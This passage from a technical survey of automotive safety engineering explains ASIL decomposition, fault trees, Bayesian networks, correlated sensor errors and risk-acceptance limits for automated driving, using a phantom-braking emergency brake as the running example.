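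The rate target applies to all the hardware behind a safety goal taken together. Walker and colleagues point out that if ten components each just meet the ASIL D limit, and any one of them can violate the goal, the system fails ten times as often as the limit allows.

### Dividing an ASIL between redundant parts

Developing every part to the highest level is expensive. ISO 26262 therefore allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant parts and give each part a lower level. These are the permitted divisions:

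| Original level | Permitted divisions |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D) or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level. Walker and colleagues reproduce the table by counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and requiring the levels of the parts to add up to at least the original level. They use this sum in their algorithm, but it is not a rule of the standard.

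The parts must also be independent: no failure may spread from one to the other, and no common cause may disable both. Two identical radars may fail this test even with separate wiring, because they can share a design flaw. ISO 26262 has a weaker condition, freedom from interference, which rules out only failures that spread. Freedom from interference is enough to keep a part with no safety role at QM, but not to divide an ASIL.

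Minimal cut sets show where an ASIL can be divided between components. In the example, the brake controller (B), the decision unit (U) and the power supply (P) can each cause the phantom braking alone, so each needs the full ASIL C. The radar causes it only together with the camera, so the radar could have ASIL B and the camera ASIL A. But the cut set {P} shows that the two sensors are not independent. The team would first have to separate their power supplies, or otherwise stop one voltage drop from affecting both. Engineers disagree about using decomposition for sensors that misjudge a scene without any fault.

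A component often contributes to several hazards, which restricts the choice further. Walker and colleagues analyse a system of six components in which two, E3 and E4, must fail together to cause an ASIL D hazard. The sum allows five divisions, from QM and D to D and QM. But either component alone can cause another hazard with ASIL A, so neither can be QM. E4 alone can also cause an ASIL C hazard, so it needs at least C. The only one of the five divisions that meets these limits is A for E3 and C for E4.

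Finding such solutions by hand soon becomes impractical. A single cut set of three basic events, each with five possible levels, already has 5³ = 125 combinations.

### Rival definitions of model-based safety assessment

Sun, Gautham and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment*, found no agreement on what model-based safety assessment includes. Some people equate it with well-known modelling languages such as AltaRica, while others also include the search for hazards. Sun and colleagues propose a minimal definition, which requires a method to model component faults and how they spread, support automatic analysis, keep the safety model consistent with the design's architecture, and evaluate whether the system remains safe when components fail.

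HiP-HOPS with an EAST-ADL model meets these conditions. The models of driving situations in section 3 do not, because they contain no component faults. Sun and colleagues tested their definition on one recent paper left out of the survey, and it met all four conditions. A stricter test would also have included methods that the definition should exclude.

Kabir, Walker and Papadopoulos, in *Model-based Dependability Analysis*, divide the field by technique instead. HiP-HOPS uses failure logic synthesis, which combines local failure rules. In the alternative, behavioural fault simulation, a program inserts a fault into a model of normal behaviour and works out the consequences, so engineers don't have to write rules for how each failure spreads. Dobi and colleagues' tool did much the same for the truck in section 3.

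Papadopoulos and colleagues object that simulation is slow when several faults occur together. A system with 1,000 possible faults has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, far too many to simulate one by one. They developed the competing method, but their objection holds for any tool that simulates each combination separately.

The methods also trade consistency with the design against the range of faults they can represent. Sun and colleagues explain that a simulated fault spreads along the paths already in the design model, so the fault analysis cannot become inconsistent with the design. But such a model may be unable to express a fault that makes a component do something entirely new. Engineers can instead build a separate safety model by hand, which can represent almost any fault but may no longer match the design after a change. The combination of EAST-ADL and HiP-HOPS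 lies between these two approaches, because it reuses the design's structure but has its own rules for failures.

### Limits of fault trees

A basic event in an ordinary fault tree either happens or does not. In the tree for the emergency brake, radar errors of two metres and fifty metres count as the same event, although only the larger one might trigger full braking. To distinguish them, engineers can add separate events for small and large errors, or convert the tree into a Bayesian network, whose variables can have more than two states.

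An ordinary AND gate also ignores the order of events. Suppose a monitor switches the emergency brake off when the decision unit fails. If the monitor fails first, nothing stops the unwanted braking when the decision unit fails. If the decision unit fails first, the monitor switches the function off, and its own later failure does no harm. The fault tree counts both sequences as dangerous. Walker and colleagues describe temporal fault trees with gates that take order into account, but these are harder to simplify.

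The calculation also depends on the events being independent. In Compliance cites evidence that analysts tend to believe events are independent after drawing them separately in a tree. An engineer who forgot the shared power supply would calculate 55 FIT instead of 70, and the result would not reveal the omission. According to Walker and colleagues, ISO 26262 suggests assessing common causes qualitatively because their rates are so difficult to estimate accurately.

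Software errors are systematic and have no comparable failure rate, so the 30 FIT for U can cover only the decision unit's hardware. Engineers can put a software fault into the tree and find its cut sets, but ISO 26262 relies on a careful development process to prevent such faults. The total of 70 FIT therefore does not measure how often faulty software would cause phantom braking.

Sun and colleagues warn that automation can make missing causes harder to notice. An engineer who builds a fault tree by hand must consider what could cause each event, whereas a tool only connects causes that someone has already entered. They also criticise the field for concentrating on failures. For instance, EAST-ADL can represent design errors, but Sun and colleagues found no clear account of how engineers should identify them.

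The steel bridge from section 4 is missing from the tree because the radar and camera both meet their specifications, which leaves no internal fault to enter. ISO also excludes nominal performance from the scope of Part 5, so the hardware targets do not apply to this case.

Basic events can include normal occurrences, however, so an engineer who knows about the bridge could add "radar detects the bridge from the dip" and "low sun blinds the camera". Together they would form a new minimal cut set in which no part is broken. Multiplying their average frequencies could still give a badly wrong estimate, because both depend on the direction of the road and the time of day. A commuter who drives east through the dip every morning may meet the bridge and the low sun together several times a week.

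## How does a Bayesian network calculate the probability of a hazard?

An ordinary fault tree calculation treats the steel bridge and the low sun in section 5 as independent, although they are connected. A Bayesian network can include whatever connects two events as a variable, so the calculation accounts for the connection.

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are uncertain variables, and an arrow runs from a parent to each child that depends on it directly. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. If a node has no parents, its table has a single row, which holds the prior probability of each state. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) traces these networks to Judea Pearl, who devised them in 1985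 as a model of how people combine information from several sources.

### From separate tables to a joint probability

The joint distribution gives the probability of every possible combination of states. In a Bayesian network, it is the product of all the tables:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | pa(X₁)) × P(X₂ | pa(X₂)) × … × P(Xₙ | pa(Xₙ)),

where pa(X) stands for the parents of X and the vertical bar means "given". This factorisation depends on the Markov condition, which Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, apply to driving hazards. Under this condition, each variable is independent of everything except its own descendants, given the states of its parents.

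A small network for the phantom braking has four variables with the values yes and no. B means that the road segment contains a metal bridge, C that the camera reports an object that is not there, R that the radar does so, and A that the decision unit requests full braking. Arrows run from B to C and R, and from C and R to A. The joint distribution is therefore

P(B, C, R, A) = P(B) × P(C | B) × P(R | B) × P(A | C, R).

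Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations. A complete table of the joint distribution needs 15 probabilities (the 16th follows because they all add up to 100%), while the network needs only nine. With 30 variables, the complete table would need more than a billion, which nobody could estimate or measure.

Koopmann and colleagues point out that the information is in the missing arrows, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. This network has no arrow between the camera and the radar, so in this model their errors are independent of each other among segments with a bridge and among segments without one.

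To reason from an effect back to its cause, engineers use Bayes' rule:

P(B | C) = P(C | B) × P(B) / P(C).

The probability that a bridge is present, given a false camera report, depends on how often bridges cause such reports, how common bridges are, and how common false reports are overall.

### A bridge that misleads both sensors

Suppose the camera and the radar each report a false object on 1% of road segments. For simplicity, the decision unit now requests full braking only if both report an object. If the errors were independent, both sensors would be wrong on 1% × 1% = 0.01% of segments.

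Now suppose 5% of segments contain a metal bridge, and each sensor errs on 10% of those segments. To keep its average error rate at 1%, each sensor must err on 0.526% of the other segments. These figures are invented.

| Segments | Share of all segments | Error rate of each sensor | Both wrong, as a share of all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a bridge | 5% | 10% | 0.0500% |
| Without a bridge | 95% | 0.526% | 0.0026% |
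| All | 100% | 1% | 0.0526% |

Both sensors are now wrong at the same time on about 0.053% of segments, or one in 1,900 instead of one in 10,000. A team that tests each sensor separately cannot see this difference, because each one still errs on 1% of segments.

By Bayes' rule, a bridge is the cause in 0.0500/0.0526 = 95% of the cases in which both sensors are wrong. Engineers can also enter evidence into the network one piece at a time. If they know only that the radar reported a false object, the probability of a bridge rises from 5% to 50%, and the probability that the camera is wrong rises from 1% to 5.3%. If they then learn that the camera reported nothing, the probability of a bridge falls slightly, to 47.5%.

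Unwanted braking becomes a hazardous event when a car is close behind. Suppose a car is close behind on 20% of segments. If traffic is independent of bridges, the hazardous event occurs on 0.0105% of segments. But bridges are common near cities, where traffic is dense. If a car is close behind on 40% of the segments with a bridge, and the overall share stays at 20%, the hazardous event occurs on 0.0205% of segments, almost twice as many. An analyst would represent this dependence with another arrow, from the bridge to the traffic, or with a parent for both, such as "near a city".

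Nodes can also have more than two states. In section 4, the radar pointed straight at the bridge because the road dipped before it. Suppose half of the bridges lie beyond such a dip, and each sensor errs 18% of the time at those bridges and 2% of the time at the others. Each sensor's average error rate at bridges is still 10%, but both sensors are now wrong on 0.085% of all segments instead of 0.053%. The two-state network underestimated this probability because it had a single "bridge" state and so left out the dip, which makes both sensors more likely to err at the same bridges.

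### Converting a fault tree into a network

*Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) gives the usual rules for converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network. Every event becomes a node with two states, each basic event's probability becomes a prior, and each gate becomes a table of conditional probabilities. The entries for an AND or OR gate are all 0% or 100%, so the network gives the same result as the tree.

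Engineers can then replace these entries with less certain ones. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) does this for the part of an automated car that combines the output of two sensors. The combined output misses an object in 95% of cases when both sensors miss it, and in 0.01% of cases when only one does. The table shows what these figures would mean for the request to brake.

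| Camera wrong | Radar wrong | AND gate | OR gate | Uncertain AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 100% | 0.01% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0.01% |
| No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unwanted request occurs on 0.0502% of segments with the uncertain gate and 0.0526% with the AND gate. Gansch and colleagues justify such entries by their model's level of detail. It describes objects in a camera picture but not pixels and bits, so it cannot predict the outcome of every case exactly.

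The same system was modelled as a fault tree and as a Bayesian network, using invented but plausible data. In the fault tree, the system never misses an object unless traffic is dense, so removing dense traffic would remove the whole risk. In the Bayesian network, removing dense traffic cuts the risk only by a factor of 3.6. The fault tree overstates the effect of removing dense traffic because its gates allow no exceptions.

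Their network also includes dense traffic as a shared cause of errors in the two sensors. Dense traffic impairs the second sensor directly and the first one indirectly, because other vehicles hide the object. Multiplying out the published tables shows that both sensors miss an object in 0.0193% of cases, compared with 0.0183% if their errors were independent. The difference is small because dense traffic affects the first sensor only slightly. Gansch and colleagues attribute 82% of the effect of dense traffic to the second sensor alone and only 2% to the first. A shared cause therefore does not always weaken redundancy much, and engineers have to calculate its effect in each case.

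For a small network, a program can calculate the probability exactly by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of states that include the hazard. For large networks, or for continuous variables such as speed and distance, engineers often estimate the probability from random samples. The program first draws states for the nodes without parents, then for their children, and so on down to the hazard. In the bridge example, both sensors would be wrong in about 53 of 100,000 simulated segments on average, and the count would fall within about 14 of that number in 95% of runs. Rarer hazards require more samples for the same relative precision.

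### Observing a cause and changing it

An analyst could reverse an arrow, recalculate the tables with Bayes' rule and get the same joint distribution, so the calculations so far do not depend on the direction of the arrows. Direction matters when engineers want to predict the effect of a change. A network whose arrows all run from cause to effect is called a causal Bayesian network.

Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x). To calculate its effect, engineers delete all arrows that lead into X and fix X at x. For example, seeing a false camera report makes a false radar report more likely, because a bridge can cause both. But if testers change the camera's software so that it reports a false object, the radar still reports a false object on only 1% of segments.

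Gansch and colleagues show how ignoring this difference can lead to a harmful design. In their invented data, a camera misses 5.5% of all objects but only 4.8% of brightly lit ones, so an engineer might decide to brighten the pictures. However, bright objects are easier to detect mainly because they are common in sunny weather. If brightness were set to high while the weather kept its usual mix, the camera would miss 5.9% of objects. Brightening the pictures raises the overall miss rate to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

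### Learning a probability from counts

The tables also have to reflect how little engineers may know about a rare error. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured the safety of its first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. It distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as whether a sensor misses a particular pedestrian. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often the sensor misses pedestrians on average. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

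Werling and colleagues describe this lack of knowledge with a beta distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible error rate between 0 and 1. Before any test, they treat all error rates as equally plausible. After f failures in n trials, the result is a beta distribution with the parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1. Its mean is

(f + 1) / (n + 2).

Their example is a system with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three sensors detect a pedestrian. A single sensor therefore cannot prevent braking by missing a pedestrian or cause it by falsely detecting one. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two.

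| | Misses in 1,000 encounters | Simple share | Estimate from the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/1002 |
| Sensor 2 | 1 | 1/1000 | 2/1002 |
| Sensor 3 | 2 | 2/1000 | 3/1002 |

Sensor 1 made no errors in 1,000 encounters, so its simple share of errors is zero, but this does not prove that it never fails. Under the beta distribution, there is still a 5% probability that its true error rate is above 0.3%.

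The vote fails if two or three sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The last term corrects for the case in which all three sensors fail, which the first three terms count three times. The result is about 1.1 in 100,000 with the estimates from the beta distribution, compared with 0.2 in 100,000 with the simple shares.

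Werling and colleagues compare this with testing the voting system as a whole, which would require about 100,000 encounters without a failure to produce the same estimate with the same formula. Knowing how the system works inside thus appears to reduce the test effort by a factor of 100.

The starting assumption also affects the result. A common alternative is Jeffreys' prior, which gives more weight to error rates near 0 and 1 and changes the estimate to (f + 0.5)/(n + 1). With the same data, the voting system's estimate falls by roughly half, to about 0.57 in 100,000.

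In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) examine the same choice for failure rates per distance driven. They recommend treating all rates as equally plausible until the industry accepts a method for including expert knowledge and data from earlier vehicles. Earlier data can mislead because even a small software change may alter how the system behaves.

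### When the sensors fail together

The estimate of 1.1 in 100,000 assumes that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues make this assumption in their first example because the sensors use different physical principles, but they explain why it may be wrong. For example, radar and lidar software can both have difficulty telling a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also lengthens the braking distance.

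Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test*, give a simple formula for two sensors with the same small error rate p. The probability that both fail is approximately

ρp + p²,

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for errors that always coincide. If p is 1 in 1,000, two uncorrelated sensors fail together once in a million cases. With a correlation of only 0.01, they do so about 11 times in a million. However good the individual sensors are, a correlation of 0.01 means that adding the second one cannot reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of 100.

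The bridge example has a correlation of about 0.043, which multiplies the double errors by five. For BMW's voter, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would raise the estimate from 1.1 in 100,000 to between about 3 and 7 in 100,000. The exact figure depends on how often all three sensors fail at once.

The 1,000 encounters are too few to show whether such a correlation exists. The sensors missed only three pedestrians in total, which is too few to estimate how often their misses coincide. By the approximation that Gottschalk and colleagues use, ruling out a correlation above 0.01 would take tens of thousands of encounters. They show that proving the correlation is low enough to get the full benefit of redundancy takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The hundredfold reduction in testing in the BMW example therefore comes largely from assuming a low correlation,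 which the omitted tests would have checked.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between the errors of paired neural networks, a type of software often used to classify objects in sensor data. The networks had to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small pictures. When both networks learned from the same examples, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for objects. Training them on separate examples lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the design of one network made hardly any difference. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a second network would reduce the probability of failure by less than half.

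Both networks saw the same picture in these simple image tasks, so the figures probably overstate the correlation between a camera and a radar. In further tests, networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, which reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. These results make it hard to justify assuming independence without evidence.

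Engineers can model the dependence in two ways. One is to find the shared cause and add it to the network. Werling and colleagues then split the test data by that cause and apply the beta formula to each part. If 1,000 segments include 50 with a bridge, and a sensor is wrong on five of those 50 and five of the other 950, the estimated error probabilities are 6/52 = 11.5% with a bridge and 6/952 = 0.63% without.

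If engineers don't know why sensor errors coincide, they can use a beta-binomial model, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as an alternative to assuming independence. In this model, the error rate varies between encounters but is the same for all sensors within an encounter, so errors tend to coincide. The model can represent the effect of bridges without including them explicitly, but engineers cannot use it to work out where to look for the problem.

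According to Betschinske and colleagues, an annex of ISO 21448 allows manufacturers to use redundancy to reduce the required testing. They stress that engineers must first analyse whether the parts are independent, or account for the dependence in the statistical model. They expect this to work mostly for parts of a function, because a second, fully independent emergency brake would usually be neither economical nor desirable.

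### Failure-rate targets for an automated vehicle

Dai and Kantarci use a fault tree and a Bayesian network to set failure-rate targets for a whole automated vehicle. The top event is a collision, and the 29 basic events include a failed camera, an incorrect path plan, bad weather and a cyberattack. They limit the total failure rate to 100 FIT, the ISO 26262 target for random hardware failures at ASIL B, and divide it among the events. They conclude that failures of the perception system, which interprets the sensor data, contribute most to the collision risk, with 46.06 FIT.

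This conclusion has little to do with real vehicles, because Dai and Kantarci assigned the failure rates at random, keeping them within 100 FIT, instead of taking them from tests, accident records or a component database. They repeated the procedure ten times and reported averages.

The result is due mostly to the structure of the tree, in which eighteen of the basic events can each cause a collision alone. Together, these eighteen account for the entire 100 FIT.

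| Part of the tree | Events that can cause a collision alone | Total rate | Average per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 8 | 46.06 FIT | 5.76 FIT |
| Decision-making | 3 | 18.85 FIT | 6.28 FIT |
| External factors | 4 | 18.93 FIT | 4.73 FIT |
| Motion control | 3 | 16.16 FIT | 5.39 FIT |

Perception has 44% of these events and 46% of the total rate. If Dai and Kantarci had divided perception into four broader events instead of eight, its share of the rate would probably have been below a third. Dividing the total rate equally would give each event 5.56 FIT. Dai and Kantarci identify three events as critical, and the reported uncertainty ranges for two of them include 5.56 FIT.

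The Bayesian network does not add the missing information. Dai and Kantarci check that it gives the same collision probability as the fault tree, 0.001 over 10,000 hours. This shows that they converted the tree correctly, but the two results would match for any failure rates. They also write that weather may reduce the accuracy of the sensors, yet the tree treats weather as a separate cause of collisions. The network could have included this effect as an arrow from weather to the sensors, and modelling such dependencies is its main advantage over a tree.

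Applying the ASIL B target to software is also questionable, because software errors have no comparable failure rate. Dai and Kantarci acknowledge that they use it only as a reference.

A team could still use the method to divide a failure budget among suppliers at the start of a project, since any division that adds up to the limit is a possible set of targets. The team would need measured failure rates to find out which part of the vehicle is most dangerous.

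### Building the network

Nyberg (2013), in *Failure Propagation Modelling for Safety Analysis Using Causal Bayesian Networks*, considers a Bayesian network for safety analysis no easier to build than a fault tree. Nyberg therefore derives the network from the requirements for each part of the system and the relations between them. ISO 26262 already obliges manufacturers to document these requirements and make them traceable, so much of the information exists before the analysis begins.

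In the emergency brake, for example, the decision unit is required not to request braking without a reason, and it can meet this requirement only if the sensors meet theirs. An arrow would therefore run from each sensor's requirement to the decision unit's. The network must be causal because its arrows have to follow the path of a failure through the system. It will also have no node for anything missing from the requirements, such as bridges.

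BayesianSafety, an open-source Python package by Maier and Mottok, starts from existing safety analyses instead. It converts fault trees into Bayesian networks, and does the same for event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an event. Users can attach a separate network of environmental conditions, such as weather and light, to the gates of a fault tree. The package can also calculate how an intervention, such as switching off one of two redundant parts, would affect the rest of the system.

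In the version Maier and Mottok first described, the link between the two networks works mainly in one direction. The package copies the chosen environmental condition into the fault tree as a new basic event with two states. If a user then enters that unwanted braking has occurred, the package updates the copy but not the original environmental network. To infer that a bridge was probably the cause and what this implies for other conditions, the user has to build a single network from the start.

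### Filling in the tables

Early in a project, experts often supply the probabilities. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* describes how engineers turn a fault tree into a network and have domain experts fill in the initial probability tables, based on the tree and the risk analysis. Gansch and colleagues prefer to learn the probabilities from data and have experts draw the arrows. Experts can usually explain why one thing causes another, but their probability estimates are prone to bias.

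Large tables make the experts' task harder. A node whose k parents have two states each needs 2ᵏ rows, so ten parents require 1,024. Suppose the camera's errors depend on four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three ranges of speed, whether a bridge is present and whether the lens is dirty. The table then has 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 rows. Few experts could say how much a dirty lens changes the error rate in light rain at dusk for each range of speed.

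Collecting data does not necessarily solve this problem. One thousand test segments would provide about seven per row and, at an error rate of 1%, only about ten errors across all 144 rows. For a row with no errors in seven trials, the beta formula gives an estimate of 1/9, or 11%, which reflects the starting assumption much more than the camera's performance.

Werling and colleagues reduce the number of parents by looking for the few conditions with the strongest effects. For continuous quantities, they replace the table with a formula. For instance, an equation with only five unknown numbers relates the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle to three conditions. They warn against dropping a condition just because its effect on each sensor is weak, since a condition that affects several sensors at once can still raise the overall risk.

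Sensitivity analysis shows which of the remaining numbers need the most care. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe the basic procedure, in which analysts vary the entries in the tables over a plausible range and observe how the result changes. The table below shows the results for the bridge example, in which both sensors are wrong on 0.053% of segments. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed, so the sensors' average error rates also change.

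| Assumption | Both wrong if the value is halved | Both wrong if the value is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of segments with a bridge (5%) | 0.028% | 0.102% |
| Error rate of both sensors at bridges (10%) | 0.015% | 0.203% |
| Error rate of both sensors elsewhere (0.526%) | 0.051% | 0.061% |

The error rate at bridges affects the hazard probability most because it enters the calculation twice, once for each sensor. The error rate on the other 95% of the road has little effect. A test team should therefore drive under more bridges instead of covering more ordinary road.

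Analysts can use the same approach to choose between design changes. Werling and colleagues simulate a self-driving car that meets a vehicle partly blocking its lane. In this illustrative case, the risk depends mainly on the car's initial speed, and controlling the car more precisely would reduce it only slightly. They therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes. BMW's framework also uses such networks to estimate how often people would be injured, and these estimates can replace some of the classes assigned by judgement in a hazard rating.

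Varying the numbers does not test the arrows or the choice of states. In the network with a two-state bridge node, no entry represents the dip in the road, so an analyst could vary every number without discovering that the dip connects the sensors' errors. A team can find such a gap by comparing how often the network predicts both sensors will be wrong together with how often they are in road tests. If the network predicts 0.053% of segments and the actual rate is 0.085%, the team would expect about 85 cases in 100,000 segments instead of the predicted 53, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

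## How much risk is acceptable when no driver can take over?

A Bayesian network can estimate how often a vehicle will injure people, but engineers need a limit to compare the estimate with. ISO 26262 gives them an ASIL instead. According to *Risk Management Core*, the standard doesn't state the risk acceptance criteria behind the ASILs or how much risk reduction each level requires.

This matters less while a driver supervises the car. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, the driver cannot control a violent steering error even with both hands on the wheel, so engineers add a simple limiter, developed to ASIL D, that caps the steering force. The driver can correct gentler errors, so these are usually rated QM. A road test can then show whether the system fails no more than, say, once in 1,000 hours.

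An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active. At Level 3 of SAE International's scale of driving automation, the driver may look away but may be prompted to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the system stays within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it is built for. At both levels, a gentle steering error can be as dangerous as a violent one.

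### Where the standard analysis breaks down

Passengers who are reading or asleep cannot prevent a collision, so controllability depends almost entirely on other road users. This raises the ratings. Only three of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure in the ASIL table get an ASIL if controllability is C1, but nine do if it is C3.

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) also point out in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that an ADS must cope with everything it meets, so the list of situations is practically endless. The five conditions in section 3 gave 162 situations for the emergency brake. Ten more conditions with three values each would raise that to about 9.6 million.

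Exposure is also no longer a fixed input. For a car with a driver, engineers can take it from traffic statistics, because the function they are analysing does not decide where and how people drive. An ADS chooses its own speed, lane and following distance, and the safety goals should influence those choices. To rate exposure, engineers therefore have to assume part of the design that the HARA should guide. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* raises a similar objection to a case study by de Gelder and colleagues, who measured exposure while experienced drivers followed a prescribed route.

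Even the hazard can depend on the driving style. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s². A driver who doesn't know about the fault expects the usual braking and may hit a pedestrian. An ADS that detects the fault can slow down to keep its usual stopping distance. At 100 km/h with normal braking of 8 m/s², that distance is about 48 metres. With the fault, the car can still stop in 48 metres from about 70 km/h.

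A HARA gives each situation a single exposure class that applies everywhere and all year round. Warg and colleagues would rather the ADS used current, local information, since snow depends on the season and pedestrians are more common on some streets than others.

### A driverless vehicle for motorway roadworks

The standard method can still work for a very restricted ADS. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) lists every rating for a Level 4 vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulders of German motorways. The protective vehicle follows a working vehicle, such as one cleaning the shoulder, at no more than 12 km/h.

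The vehicle has four operating modes. In Manual Mode, a person drives it to and from the site. In Follow Mode, it keeps about 90 metres behind the working vehicle, using lane markings and its own sensors. In Coupled Mode, it closes the gap to about 10 metres to pass the lanes where traffic joins or leaves the motorway. In Safe Halt, which it enters whenever it leaves its permitted limits, it stands still.

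Experts from the project's industrial partners went through the functions, which include steering, changing mode, detecting obstacles and displaying the current mode. Their table has 59 entries, of which four have ASIL D, one has C, 21 have B, two have A and 31 have QM. The experts derived 17 safety goals. These are some of the ratings:

| Malfunction | Situation | S, E, C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
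| Full braking without a reason | Manual Mode, on the road with a vehicle behind | S2, E4, C3 | C |
| Steering beyond the specified limit | Follow Mode, next to the right lane | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| Drifting slowly off the hard shoulder | Follow Mode, cars in the right lane | S3, E4, C1 | B |
| Drifting slowly off the hard shoulder | Follow Mode, a truck hides the vehicle from the truck behind it | S2, E4, C2 | B |
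| No reaction to an obstacle | Follow Mode, a person stands in front of a stopped car | S2, E2, C1 | QM |

The first row is the phantom braking from section 1, with the same three classes. Stolte and colleagues assume that the driver behind follows at 35 metres, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 90 km/h, this driver would have more than 20 metres to spare if the vehicle ahead braked at 4 metres per second squared, the case the experts rated C2. If it braked at more than about 5.7 metres per second squared, the two vehicles would collide.

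The team first set a single steering goal, not to leave the hard shoulder, with ASIL D, which also applied to the sensors that find the lane markings. It then limited the steering angle and split the goal in two. Preventing steering beyond the limit kept ASIL D. Within the limit, the vehicle drifts into the right lane at only about 0.4 metres per second, which gives other drivers time to react, so the goal for lane detection fell to ASIL B. The limiter in the lane-keeping example works the same way, except that here the drivers of other cars correct the remaining error.

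Some ratings are questionable. If the display shows the wrong mode, the vehicle can drift into traffic, and both entries for this event are rated ASIL A. But compared with entries elsewhere in the table that have the same written reasons, one has a lower controllability class and the other a lower severity class. With the classes used in those other entries, both would be ASIL B. Two more entries have exposure E0 because the operating instructions forbid automated driving without a vehicle to follow. This rating assumes that people obey the instructions.

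Stolte and colleagues based severity and controllability entirely on expert judgement, and they warn that experts alone may miss scenarios. Even for this simple task, they needed several rounds to reach a consistent result. Their original plan let the vehicle use the right lane to drive around obstacles, but they dropped this because it was too difficult with the project's resources.

### A driver that follows spoken-style instructions

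*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to SimLingo, a much less restricted system. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions and comments. The main concern is an instruction that would be dangerous to follow, such as one to reverse while a pedestrian is behind the car.

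Yu and colleagues list five functions, including interpreting the camera picture, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and combine them with nine scenarios, such as overtaking, making a U-turn and reversing. They then work out what happens if a function fails in each scenario, rate the hazardous events and write safety goals. They add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction.

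The method can handle a learned driver to this extent because a HARA starts from what the vehicle does. A car that reverses into a pedestrian is dangerous however its software works. But the nine scenarios describe manoeuvres and leave out the road, the weather and other people. For example, "reversing" covers both an empty car park and a school entrance, which need different ratings.

Yu and colleagues give the safe events no risk ratings because they regard them as harmless. However, a car that wrongly rejects a safe instruction can also hurt someone, for instance if a passenger sees a child and tells the car to stop. An analyst could cover this case by treating the wrong rejection as a malfunction and rating it like any other.

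SimLingo drives in a simulator, where nobody can be injured, and one reason Yu and colleagues give for SimLingo to accept safe instructions is to avoid the simulator's penalty points. They use the HARA to structure a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. They do not measure how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, so their study shows that engineers can fill in a HARA for such a model, but not that the list of hazards is complete or that the model is safe.

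### Setting limits on injuries instead of listing situations

Warg and colleagues propose starting from the harm. A company defines consequence classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. These limits form the quantitative risk norm, which can also include classes for events without injuries, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h.

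The company then divides all possible incidents into types, for example by who is involved and how fast they collide. Each type gets its own limit and becomes a safety goal. The limits must satisfy

p₁ⱼf₁ + p₂ⱼf₂ + … + pₙⱼfₙ < Fⱼ for every class j,

where fₖ is the permitted frequency of incident type k, pₖⱼ is the share of those incidents that lead to consequence j, and Fⱼ is the limit for that consequence.

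The table gives an example with three incident types. All figures are per billion hours of driving. Warg and colleagues use the 70% and 30% in the first row as an illustration, and the other figures are invented.

| Incident type | Permitted incidents | Light injury | Moderate or severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 200 | 70%: 140 | 30%: 60 | 0 |
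| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 to 70 km/h | 60 | 20%: 12 | 60%: 36 | 20%: 12 |
| Being hit from behind after needless braking | 500 | 60%: 300 | 10%: 50 | 1%: 5 |
| Total | | 452 | 146 | 17 |
| Limit of the class | | 500 | 150 | 10 |

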